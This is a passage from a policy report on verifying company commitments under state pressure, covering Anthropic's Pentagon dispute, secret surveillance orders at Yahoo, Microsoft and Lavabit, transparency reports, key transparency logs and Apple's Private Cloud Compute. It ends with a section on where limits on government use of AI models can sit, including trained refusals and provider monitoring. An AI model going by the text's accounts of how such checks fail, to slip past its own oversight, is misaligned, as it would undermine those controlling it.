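A refusal, even a sincere one, is limited by its wording. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because "today's frontier AI models" are not reliable enough, so it could permit them without breaking its word if it later decided that its models had become reliable. Its objection to surveillance rests on fundamental rights, so better models would not remove it. That objection covers only Americans, however, and does not stop an American agency from using Claude to analyse the messages of foreigners abroad.

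A firm that resists state pressure may still give up other commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon, the company dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone could leave the lead to less careful developers.

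In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls, but it withdrew the models, which became available again on 1 July.

| Pressure on Anthropic | What holding out would have cost | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's request to drop all restrictions, autumn 2025 | Perhaps a wider military role | Dropped all but two |
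| Competition from other AI developers, February 2026 | Perhaps its place among the leading developers | Dropped the unilateral pause |
| Pentagon's ultimatum, February 2026 | A contract and perhaps billions in sales | Refused |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Penalties for breaking the law | Withdrew two models |

Critics see the dropped pause commitment as proof that Anthropic abandons its principles when they become expensive. That is partly right. Pausing alone could have lost the company its position in the industry, which is worth far more than its sales to the military. The two February decisions are therefore consistent with a company that would accept the expected loss from keeping its military limits but not the larger loss from a unilateral pause. But the pause was also the limit that bore most directly on the dangers Anthropic was founded to address, and the company dropped it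 without any government asking it to.

Defenders can answer that the two limits had different purposes. Refusing to supply an autonomous weapon keeps Anthropic's own model out of it, whatever other companies do. A pause by one company works only if it makes AI development safer overall, and a rival could undo that benefit by carrying on. Someone can sincerely hold to the first policy and think the second futile. But the same reasoning applies to the refusal, because the Pentagon could also go to a rival. OpenAI announced an agreement with it on the day Hegseth cut Anthropic off.

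Some sources of resolve carry over from one limit to another. The same leaders make the decisions, the same staff may resign over them, and a broken promise in one area would damage trust in the rest. However, the February refusal is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if it had more to lose, the public was less interested or the pressure came from competitors. Amodei's reputation is also tied to the military limits in a way that a successor's would not be.

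The refusal is even weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would disobey a legal order. In February no law obliged the company to accept the Pentagon's terms. Any supplier may decline a contract, and the customer may then go elsewhere. Defying a court order or a statute carries different penalties, and Anthropic never promised to do it. The company said that punishment would not change its "position" and that it would sue.

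The export controls are only a partial test, because obeying them meant withholding a product, and none of Anthropic's stated limits forbade that. The Defense Production Act would have been a much harder test. If Hegseth had used it, Anthropic would have had to supply Claude for the uses it had refused, win a suspension in court or break the law. Its conduct in both disputes suggests that it would have sued at once. Nobody outside the company can tell from its actions in 2026 whether it would have supplied the model while a judge considered the case.

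## Secret orders and hidden cooperation

Outsiders could follow Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because both sides were largely free to talk about it. An email provider that receives a surveillance order from the same government usually has to keep it secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the provider complied at once, fought and lost, or never received an order.

Secrecy of this kind lowers the chance of exposure. In the model from earlier in the report, the weak firm refuses in public and complies in secret whenever that chance is below 15 percent. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding out each year, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding out within three years and about a 19 percent chance within four. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years could therefore accept a risk that would deter one who expects to stay for four.

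### What firms may not say

A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records, such as names, addresses and billing details, but not the contents of messages. The FBI can issue one without a judge's approval, and it can forbid the recipient from disclosing the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could do harm. Since 2015 a recipient who objects can make the government justify the ban in court, and the FBI has to review old bans. In June 2016 Yahoo used the new rules to publish three letters it had received.

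The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret American court, approves surveillance aimed at foreign powers. Its orders are classified. With rare exceptions, its judges hear only from the government, and by the end of 2016 only three of their rulings had gone to appeal, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016).

In ordinary criminal cases, a judge can attach a secrecy order to a warrant if telling the customer might endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. Microsoft challenged orders of this kind in its 2016 lawsuit.

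Britain bans companies from revealing technical capability notices, and the government's policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" that one exists. If officials denied the existence of a notice whenever there was none, their silence in other cases would reveal that there was one. They therefore give the same answer every time. The tribunal refused to accept this policy in Apple's case.

### Yahoo's secret lawsuit

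In 2007 the US government directed Yahoo to help monitor, without individual warrants, customers the government believed to be abroad. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014), Yahoo refused, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but it lost in April 2008.

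In ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), Yahoo's lawyers described what followed. They could read the ruling four days after the judge issued it, but could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer that same day. Yahoo still did not comply, so the government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fines would have totalled about $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight, and $7.2 billion after twelve, which was roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2008.

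The court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt. It lost the appeal that August. The appeal court published a censored version of its opinion in January 2009 with the company's name blacked out, and the government told the lawyers they could not tell anyone about the case for 25 years.

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden listed Yahoo among the participants in PRISM, a program through which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from internet companies, and this made Yahoo look like a willing partner. On 14 June Yahoo asked the court to publish the rulings on its challenge, and the government soon agreed that Yahoo's name was no longer secret, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. A month later the digital rights group EFF gave Yahoo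 a gold star for the challenge, The Next Web (2013) reported.

In one respect, Yahoo's secret refusal is better evidence of resolve than most public ones, because a firm that refuses in secret gains no customers by it, so the commercial gain b in the model is zero. Elizabeth Banker, the Yahoo lawyer who managed the case, wrote that the company had no "expectation of publicity or PR". She had an interest in saying so, but a company facing 25 years of silence could hardly have been fighting for publicity. However, Yahoo may simply have expected to win, and it was not willing to pay the fines.

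Yahoo's defeat in court also weakened other technology firms' resistance without their customers knowing. With the court's permission, the government showed those firms documents from the case to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over users'*.

### Yahoo's email scanner

In May 2015 Yahoo's security team found an unfamiliar program on the company's email servers and thought hackers had broken in. Yahoo's own email engineers had installed it a few weeks earlier. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (October 2016) revealed the program, relying on two former employees and a third person. They said Yahoo had obeyed a classified order to search all incoming mail for a particular set of characters, and that the program stored matching messages for remote retrieval.

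Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives decided not to fight the order, partly because they expected to lose. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned when he found out, according to the sources. When he announced he was joining Facebook, he did not mention any problem at Yahoo.

When Yahoo was accused of scanning email, it first told reporters only that it was a law-abiding company. The next day a spokesman called the story misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". Hackett (2016), in *What to Make of Yahoo's Email-Scanning Allegations*, wrote that, as critics noticed, the present tense left open whether the program had existed the year before. Google, by contrast, said that it had never received such a request and would answer "no way" if it did. A firm that has received no order is free to say that, so a narrow denial from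 a firm that could have issued a broad one should arouse suspicion.

Reuters' sources said the search aimed to isolate the digital signature of one person or a small team working for a foreign government. Yahoo later asked the government to declassify information that would clarify the matter, according to Privacy SOS. Reuters never established whether Yahoo handed over any data, so the public account still rests mainly on anonymous sources.

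Yahoo's earlier lawsuit, which became public in 2013, was a poor guide to its later conduct. Within two years, the company received another broad order and did not fight it. Marissa Mayer had become chief executive in 2012, and the 2008 defeat made a second lawsuit look hopeless. Some experts told Reuters that Yahoo could still have objected to the breadth of the search and to having to write new software, an objection Apple also raised over the San Bernardino phone.

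### Microsoft's slogan

In April 2013, Microsoft launched an advertising campaign with the slogan "Your privacy is our priority". That July, the Guardian reported on further Snowden documents about the company's work with the NSA. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft gave NSA access to encrypted messages* (2013), the documents indicated that the agency could collect email and chat messages before Microsoft encrypted them, read files in Microsoft's cloud storage "without separate authorization" and record Skype video calls.

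In *Responding to government legal demands for customer data*, Microsoft replied that it gave no government direct access, encryption keys or the ability to break its encryption. When the law obliged it, it retrieved the contents of specified accounts itself from its servers, where they were not encrypted. It admitted discussing compliance with the government and changing its storage service's procedures to keep up with legal demands. In a statement printed by The Next Web (2013), it conceded that when it updates a product, the law may require it to "maintain the ability to provide information". It asked permission to say more, and government lawyers refused.

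The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. Encryption between a customer and Microsoft stops eavesdroppers on the network, but Microsoft can still read the messages on its servers. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency with access to classified files, explained that under PRISM the government sends a company identifiers such as email addresses, and the company must hand over those accounts' communications. That is closer to Microsoft's description than to the "direct access" several newspapers had reported.

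Microsoft inherited some of the cooperation from Skype. Schwartz (2013), in *Microsoft Helped NSA Siphon Hotmail, Skype User Data*, dates the order covering Skype to 4 February 2011, three months before Microsoft agreed to buy the company. He also thought Microsoft could have done little differently. It could have gone to court, but Yahoo had already tried that and lost.

Microsoft's slogan did not commit the company to anything, because it named no demand that the company would refuse. Customers who took it to mean that American agencies could not read their email were mistaken, and the secrecy rules prevented Microsoft from correcting them in any detail.

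### Lavabit

Lavabit was a small Texas email service that Snowden used. In June 2013 the FBI asked its owner, Ladar Levison, for one customer's records and then for live data on who was exchanging email with the account. Levison said he could not supply the live data because the customer had turned on encryption. He later offered to collect the data himself. The government rejected his terms and demanded the encryption keys, which protected all of Lavabit's customers.

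A judge ordered Levison to hand over Lavabit's encryption keys by 2 August. Levison supplied them as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, which the government called illegible, according to The Next Web (2013). The judge then fined him $5,000 a day. On 7 August Levison delivered a disk containing the keys and shut down the service, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*.

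Ladar Levison gave up Lavabit's encryption keys after two days of fines and then closed the service, so agents had no new mail to use them on. His closing message said he did not wish to "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but he could not explain what had happened, and many people concluded that he had closed Lavabit rather than comply. The government complained that he had "alerted all of Lavabit's users, including the target of the investigation" (HITB's *In Lavabit Appeal, U.S. Doubles Down on Access to Web Crypto Keys*).

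Closing down is about as costly a signal as a firm can send. A weak firm would not copy it to win customers, because it would have no service left to sell them. Levison's closure also partly got around the secrecy order, because customers could see that the service had gone even though the judge could forbid him to describe the demand. The authorities still threatened him with arrest for saying too much, according to the New York Times, as quoted by Legal Insurrection (2013).

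The ban on identifying the target of the Lavabit investigation stayed in place after the target was revealed. Techdirt's *Apparent Redaction Failure Leads To Government Confirming Target Of Lavabit Investigation* reports that in 2016 the government published court papers without blacking out Snowden's Lavabit address, and that Levison's lawyer still declined to comment on it. A judge lifted the remaining restrictions that June.

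| Case | What outsiders saw | What later emerged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's lawsuit, 2007–08 | An opinion without its name, then its name on the PRISM list | It had refused and lost | About 5½ years for the name, 8½ for the last court files |
| Yahoo's scanner, 2015 | Statements about earning users' trust | It searched all incoming mail | About 17 months |
| Microsoft and Skype, 2011–13 | A privacy slogan | Both handed over data under secret orders | About 2½ years from the Skype order |
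| Lavabit, 2013 | A closing message that hinted at government pressure | Levison gave up the keys, then closed | About 2 months, and 2½ years for official confirmation of the target |

### Transparency reports

Transparency reports are statistics that companies regularly publish about government demands. Google published the first in April 2010, and many companies followed after the Snowden leaks. At first the US government allowed only combined totals. Microsoft could announce that it had received between 6,000 and 7,000 demands in six months, but not how many came from the surveillance court. Microsoft and Google sued, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let companies publish national security figures as ranges.

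A 2015 US law lets companies report the national security demands they receive in several formats, with bands from 100 to 1,000 wide. Reports that use the narrowest bands combine every kind of demand and cover a year that ended at least a year earlier. The lowest band always starts at zero, so a firm with no orders and a firm with 499 can both report "0–499". A company must leave the first surveillance order on any product out of its figures for 540 days. Twitter sued in 2014 to publish exact numbers, but lost on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

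Yahoo's email scanning program shows how little transparency reports reveal when they publish totals in bands of 500. Yahoo's report opened with Mayer's assurance that "we fight hard to preserve" users' trust but omitted the program, according to *Yahoo scanned users’ email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2016). Even if the report had counted the order, it would probably have added only one order and one search term to the totals. Readers could not have known that the order covered hundreds of millions of accounts.

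Most companies use transparency reports to present themselves well. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton (2024), in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, coded all 88 reports they could find with data for 2021. The company presented itself as a protector of its users in 66 of them (75 percent) and as merely complying with the law in 20. These categories reflect a report's tone rather than how much protection users get. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi counts as a protector because it mentions a right to privacy, while ProtonMail, an encrypted email service, counts as passive because it mainly explains its procedures. According to a UNC Center for Media Law and Policy summary of a 2025 follow-up study, large firms publish such reports to seek legitimacy and smaller ones copy them.

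Nobody has measured how accurate the reports are, because that would require access to the orders. Reid and colleagues studied how companies describe themselves and did not check their counts. They cite a comparison by Urman and Makhortykh, who found "vast discrepancies" in what companies include. False figures are probably rare in the United States, since the government knows the true number and the company would risk a fraud case, but leaving information out is much safer for the company.

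The European Union's Digital Services Act has since made some reports compulsory. Online platforms must report the orders they receive from member states, and the first reports in a common format were due in early 2026. The requirement does not cover American or Chinese demands. Elsewhere reporting is mostly voluntary and can lapse, as it did at Twitter, which published no full report between Elon Musk's takeover in 2022 and September 2024. Transparency reports therefore make it a little more likely that a practice involving many orders will be exposed, but hardly change the chance for a single sweeping order.

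### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it received one. Britain's policy of neither confirming nor denying is meant to prevent such inferences by keeping the answer the same whether or not an order exists.

Canaries have given some real warnings. The American email provider Riseup let its canary lapse in late 2016, and in February 2017 it confirmed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants after running out of legal options. The warrants concerned an extortion ring and a ransomware operation, which few of Riseup's users would have wanted to protect. Reddit dropped the canary from its annual report in 2016, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said only that he had been advised not to say anything either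 way.

When a canary disappears, readers cannot tell what the order demanded or whether the company fought it, and they learn nothing about later orders. The canary may also have lapsed by mistake. EFF and its partners ran a website to track canaries, but they closed it in 2016, after little more than a year, partly because changes in the wording were hard to interpret.

American courts have not settled whether a judge could order a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false. In 2015 Australia made it an offence to disclose whether a warrant for a journalist's data exists, which rules out canaries about those warrants. Some firms still publish canaries. Cloudflare, an internet company, has for years listed things it says it has never done, such as handing over encryption keys. A canary makes outsiders more likely to learn of an order only if the company wants them to, because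 a firm that intends to comply in secret can leave a false one in place.

### Assessors and rankings

Someone from outside could inspect how a company handles government demands. The Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, arranges this for its members. Every two or three years, an independent assessor interviews staff and studies sample cases. The network's board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the shared principles, and the public sees a summary.

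Assessors see more than readers of transparency reports do, but companies cannot legally show them classified orders. EFF left the network in October 2013 for this reason, saying it could no longer vouch for companies that were unable to tell it about government surveillance. The Yahoo case supports its concern. In July 2016 the board found Yahoo and four other companies compliant, and three months later Reuters published its story about the scanner. The assessor either never learned of the program or could not report it. The network also has no access to firms that have not joined, such as Apple.

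Rankings are less direct evidence of secret cooperation because they mostly grade published policies. In June 2015 EFF gave Yahoo full marks in *Who Has Your Back*, its annual comparison of how companies respond to government demands. Yahoo's security team had found the company's secret email scanner a month earlier. EFF last ranked companies on data demands in 2017. Ranking Digital Rights scored the largest technology firms again in 2025, also from what they publish. Rankings probably do improve policies, since firms dislike losing stars publicly. But they barely raise the chance that secret cooperation is exposed, and a firm that complies in secret can use a high score as cover.

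### Leaks, whistleblowers and court files

Two of the four secrets in the table became public because insiders talked. The chance of such a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is about 10 percent with 10 insiders and about 39 percent with 50. A firm can lower the risk by telling fewer people, as Yahoo did when it kept its security team out of the project. This backfired because that team's job was to look for unexplained programs.

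Leaked documents also have their biases. The Snowden files gave the NSA's view of its partners, and an agency's internal slides may exaggerate what it can do. Yahoo does not seem to have volunteered for PRISM, but the first leaks did not show that it had fought taking part. Former employees may have grievances, and reporters can seldom show readers the proof.

Insiders take a risk when they reveal secret cooperation. American law does not protect staff who give classified orders to the press, although they can go to Congress or an inspector general. Private contracts can also silence people. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had developed censorship tools for the Chinese government years earlier, when it hoped to enter that market. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her account false. An arbitrator had already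 ordered her to stop promoting her book about the company because of an agreement she signed when she left.

Court files are the most reliable evidence, as they were in Microsoft's Irish case, but a company is more likely to ask a court to unseal a case that makes it look good. Yahoo spent nearly three years getting a court to release the records of its failed 2008 challenge to government directives. Firms that obeyed the same directives without objecting had no such records to release.

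More of the secret court's opinions are slowly becoming public. In 2015 Congress required the government to review significant opinions for release, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit by EFF produced 73 of 79 disputed documents by August 2018, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government still decides what to black out, and in 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the public has a constitutional right to see the opinions. Official oversight weakened in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members of the oversight board that had explained PRISM, leaving it without enough members to issue reports.

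Secrecy orders in criminal cases still hide both cooperation and refusal. In 2023, prosecutors investigating the attempt to overturn the 2020 election sought the phone records of Republican members of Congress and obtained orders forbidding the phone companies to tell the lawmakers. Verizon handed over records. AT&T questioned the legal basis, and the prosecutors did not pursue its records further. In the autumn of 2025, the lawmakers learned how each company had responded, but only because a Senate committee had obtained the documents and questioned the companies.

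## Limits built into the technology

Leaks and court files revealed what Yahoo, Microsoft and Lavabit had done, but only months or years later. A firm can give outsiders something to check sooner by building its limit into the product. If it only promises not to read users' messages, it can break that promise under a secrecy order. If it says it cannot read them, it is making a claim about how the product works, which engineers with no ties to the firm can test.

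A technical limit also makes a firm's resolve less important, because if the firm has nothing to hand over, its customers are equally safe whether or not it would give in to pressure. But "cannot" usually means "cannot with the present software". In the San Bernardino case, for example, a court ordered Apple to write new software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Outsiders therefore have to check both the design and whether the firm has changed it.

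### Keys that the company does not hold

End-to-end encryption uses pairs of keys. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026), an engineer at the messaging service Signal, explains how its app uses them. The app creates a public key and a private key on the user's phone, where the private key stays. Signal gives the public key to anyone who wants to write to that user. The sender's app encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Signal carries the message but cannot decrypt it, so a court that orders Signal to produce the text will get nothing readable.

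End-to-end encryption protects the contents of messages but not all the data about them, because a service has to know where to deliver a message. According to an FBI document released in 2021, WhatsApp could tell agents whom a target was exchanging messages with, in updates every 15 minutes. Signal keeps less data. When an American grand jury subpoenaed it in 2016, it could supply only the dates on which an account was created and last connected. Even with Apple's Advanced Data Protection turned on, Apple can still read a customer's iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, because these have to work with other companies' software. The recipient of an encrypted message can also show it to the police.

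The company that writes the app can weaken it too. A new version could copy each message before encrypting it, or send the private key to a server. In 2020, French police did something similar to EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones popular with criminals. They got into its servers, sent malware to the phones and read the messages of tens of thousands of users without breaking the encryption. EncroChat had not agreed to this. A company acting under a secret order could do the same more easily, and could send the altered version to just one person.

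Four tools make such changes harder to hide.

| Tool | What it proves | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published source code with reproducible builds | The program matches the published code | That somebody competent has read the code |
| Public log of software releases | The firm has disclosed this release | That somebody examines each release |
| Public log of encryption keys | Everyone sees the same key for an account | That users' apps and the auditors keep checking |
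| Hardware proof of server code | The server started an approved program | The chip maker, those with access to the machine, and the program itself |

### From source code to the program on the phone

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the program that a phone runs. A company could publish one version of the code and compile another, so publication alone proves little. Outsiders often cannot check for this by compiling the published code themselves, because two compilations of the same code can differ in details such as the recorded time. A build is reproducible if the developers have removed these differences, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Signal publishes instructions for checking its Android app this way. iPhone apps are harder to check because Apple encrypts the copies in its store.

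In 2024, an attacker who had spent years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used piece of free software, put a backdoor into two releases. The backdoor depended on a file that was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository. An engineer found it because logins took about half a second longer than they should have. Rebuilding the program from the repository and comparing the result with the release would have shown a difference. However, a match proves only that the program came from the published code, so this check would miss a backdoor written into that code.

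A volunteer who checks her own copy of an app learns nothing about the copy that the company sends to a suspect. A public log can help if the company enters a fingerprint of every release and phones install only releases in the log. The company can still write a special version for one target, but it has to list that version, and researchers can then ask why the log contains a release that nobody else received. Most phone apps have no such check. WhatsApp's web version has had an optional one since 2022, a browser extension that compares the code a user receives with a fingerprint held by Cloudflare.

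### How 20 hashes check a million entries

A log would be of little use if every phone had to download all of it. A hash function solves this by turning any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. With the common function SHA-256, the hash is 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, which gives a row half as long. The operator repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. With 1,048,576 entries, this takes 20 rounds.

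To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash paired with the entry's branch at each of the 20 levels. The phone hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of these hashes, combines that result with the second, and so on. If the entry is in the log, the final result equals the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 megabytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

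The IETF's *RFC 9162*, an internet standard for logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth is present, the operator supplies the hash of the third, the joint hash of the first two and the joint hash of the last three. Combining the fourth entry's hash with these three, one at a time, produces the root.

The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose a phone saved the root when the example log had four entries. After three more entries, the operator supplies their joint hash. The phone combines this with the old root and gets the new root, which could not happen if the operator had altered any of the first four entries. According to Certificate Transparency's *How Log Proofs Work*, the same check on a log of 10 million certificates takes 24 hashes.

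### A key swapped for one target

Suppose a government secretly orders a messaging company to let it read what Bob writes to Alice. When Bob's app asks for Alice's public key, the company's server sends back the police's key instead. The police decrypt Bob's message, re-encrypt it with Alice's real key and send it on. Bob and Alice notice nothing. Signal users could always detect this by comparing a long "safety number" with each other, but according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit*, almost nobody did.

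Since August 2026 Signal has recorded the public key for each phone number and username in a log, in a form that hides the details from auditors. A false key for a user would now have to go into that log. The user's app regularly looks up the user's own entry, so it would find a key that the user's phone never created.

The company could try to avoid this by keeping a separate log for Bob. The proofs in that log would all be valid, because a hash tree shows only that a log is consistent with itself. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, point out that every existing design relies on something outside the system to catch this kind of split, such as a public bulletin board or auditors who compare the logs they see. Signal relies on three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. Each is supposed to sign only one version of the log. According to Trail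 of Bits (2026), the app requires all three to have signed within the past seven days, so a malicious server could show Bob a different log for at most a week before he began to see warnings.

The company could also enter a false key and restore the real one before Alice's app checked her entry. To catch this, Bob would have to look her up again, see that her key had changed and ask her about it through another channel. Alice's app checks her entry automatically, but Bob has to open a menu and tap a button to check it. He also needs her phone number, so the check does not work for contacts he knows only by username.

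The log therefore detects a key swap but does not prevent it, and the police might read several days of messages before anyone notices. The warning is also easy to ignore, because if Alice's app finds an unexpected key, it displays a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable" for her device, and the same message can appear for harmless reasons.

Audits can fail for harmless reasons. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a 2025 talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp, describes an audit of WhatsApp's key log. When the log stopped publishing updates, a backlog built up, the proofs grew to six times their usual size and the auditor could not keep up. The speakers reported that neither the log nor the auditor had been corrupted so far. These are the operators' own findings, but outsiders can repeat some of the work. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor*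 is a public tool for checking its audit proofs, and Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from scratch instead of reusing Signal's code.

Even an unreliable alarm can deter a company that would have to swap many keys. Suppose each swap has a 2 percent chance of becoming public. With eight targets, the chance of exposure is just under 15 percent, the point at which the weak firm in the earlier model stops complying in secret. With 100 targets, it is about 87 percent. A key log therefore protects much better against routine surveillance than against an operation aimed at one person.

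There are few auditors. Cloudflare audits the key logs of WhatsApp, Signal and, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), Messenger. Signal's two outside auditors are both American, so the American government might try to order them and Signal to sign a second log in secret. Nobody has tested in public whether American law allows this. Kucherenko and her co-authors propose replacing auditors with users' contacts, whose apps would compare what they had received. Their proof assumes that every user is always online, so the scheme is not ready for use.

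### Proof of what a server runs

Encryption keys held on phones do not protect data that a server has to process. A large AI model running on a server, for example, needs the readable text of an email to summarise it. Researchers generally cannot check an AI provider's claim that it does not keep its users' requests, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* acknowledged in 2024. The document introduced a system of the same name, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone.

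Apple promises not to keep the data, and it tries to design its servers so that it comes closer to being unable to. A security chip in each server records hashes of the software the server is running and signs the list. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the same hashes in a public log of releases. It encrypts the request only after these checks pass, and only servers that passed can decrypt it. The servers are designed to delete the request after answering, and they encrypt their storage with a new random key every time they restart.

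The system also makes it difficult to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and Apple's equipment routes each request without information about who sent it. A government that wanted one person's requests would probably have to make Apple change the software for everyone and list the change in the log. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so altered software could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

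In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple remains the only company that can approve the software. For components that could leak data if someone tampered with them, the proof has to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors.

Outsiders have been able to examine Apple's Private Cloud Compute more closely than most companies' promises allow. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineers the software on iPhones and Macs. It confirms that the software follows the published protocol and that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. It also reports that the servers accepted a supposedly single-use access token between two and five times, and skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published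 code. These tokens control who may use the service and help keep requests anonymous, so the flaws did not expose what people had asked. But the findings show that a server's behaviour can differ from its documentation. Apple does not provide reproducible builds for the system, which makes such differences harder to find.

Another researcher, from Sentry Security, found a way to plant files on a server as it started up. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reported that this could redirect the server's logs, which included the length of a prompt and the app it came from. The hardware proof covered the approved programs but not the changeable files that influence them, so an altered server looked the same as a clean one. The researcher tested this only in Apple's research environment. Apple fixed the flaw and paid a $150,000 bounty.

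The chips are also a weak point. In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor, could extract the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's proofs. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack, called TEE.fail, also undermined NVIDIA's proofs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its products are not meant to resist such physical attacks.

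*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres are better protected, because an attacker has to reach the machine. This protects less against governments than against thieves, since the company guarding the building may itself be under government orders. Apple's use of Google's data centres helps a little, because Google controls the machines and Apple controls the software, but both companies are subject to American courts.

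Even a sound proof identifies a program without describing what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small model of Apple's system for authenticating photographs and ran two programs on it. Both passed the same checks and returned identical versions of 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a reduced copy almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple keeps anything. Someone examining the program that kept the data could have found the hidden step, so the guarantee depends on researchers continuing to read what Apple publishes.

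### Bans, withdrawals and other routes

A state can ban a service whose messages it cannot read. Russia blocked Signal in August 2024. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp across the country in May and July 2016 because it had not handed over messages that it said it could not read. But a ban does not let the state read messages already sent, and the public notices it. WhatsApp had about 100 million Brazilian users, and higher courts lifted both blocks within about a day. Signal has far fewer users, so it is much more exposed to a ban.

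A state can also order a company to withdraw the protection, as Britain in effect did with Apple's encrypted backups. Keeping the keys on users' devices cannot prevent this, but it makes the withdrawal visible. Some customers will still miss the announcement, and people who join later may never learn that the protection existed.

Investigators can often get the data without the company's help. The FBI opened the San Bernardino phone without Apple, and The Next Web reports that Russian hackers targeted Signal users' linked devices and recovery keys instead of its encryption. For the person under investigation, the result may be the same as if the company had cooperated. But investigators have to work on one person or device at a time, and the company does not have to break its promise. A company without the keys could search all of its customers' incoming messages, as Yahoo secretly did with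 email, only by changing the app on every phone.

The most serious objection is that no company should be able to put evidence beyond a court's reach, as William Barr, then the US attorney general, argued in 2019. On this view, democracies settled the conflict between privacy and public safety by having judges issue warrants only for good cause. An engineer who makes every warrant useless overrides that settlement without a vote, and the victims of serious crimes are harmed as a result.

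Defenders of these limits reply that others could also use any access built for courts. In 2024 American officials confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and copied information collected under court orders. Apple also argued in 2016 that other governments would demand the same access. A warrant has never guaranteed that evidence exists, since people have always been able to burn letters or talk in private.

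The example of burned letters is weaker than the security argument, because few people burned all their letters, while an app can protect a billion people's messages by default. The security argument is strong against access built into everyone's device, but it does not prove that such access always does more harm than unsolved crimes. Elected legislators can reasonably weigh these harms and decide against the companies. If they pass a public law, users know what protection they have. A secret order to weaken one person's app keeps that knowledge from users and voters, and public logs are best at exposing this kind of order.

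## Checking limits on what governments do with AI models

Researchers can test Signal's encryption because Signal publishes its code and lets outside auditors check its key log, but they cannot do this for an AI model on a military network. The developer's promise is about how its customer uses the model, and the customer controls most of the evidence.

### Four places to put a limit

An AI company can write a limit into its contract with an agency and end the contract if the agency violates that limit. It can also rely on its usage policy, the published list of uses it forbids to customers in general. Anyone can read the policy, but the company can change it on its own, and a contract can override it, as Anthropic's looser terms for military users did.

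The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, which works even when nobody is monitoring the model's use. Or it can run the model on computers it controls, where it can screen requests, keep logs and cut off a user. It loses that control if the customer installs a copy on the customer's own machines.

| Where the limit sits | What a breach would look like | Who could see it on a classified network |
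|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agency uses the model for something the contract forbids | Agency staff, and the company if it has logs or cleared employees there |
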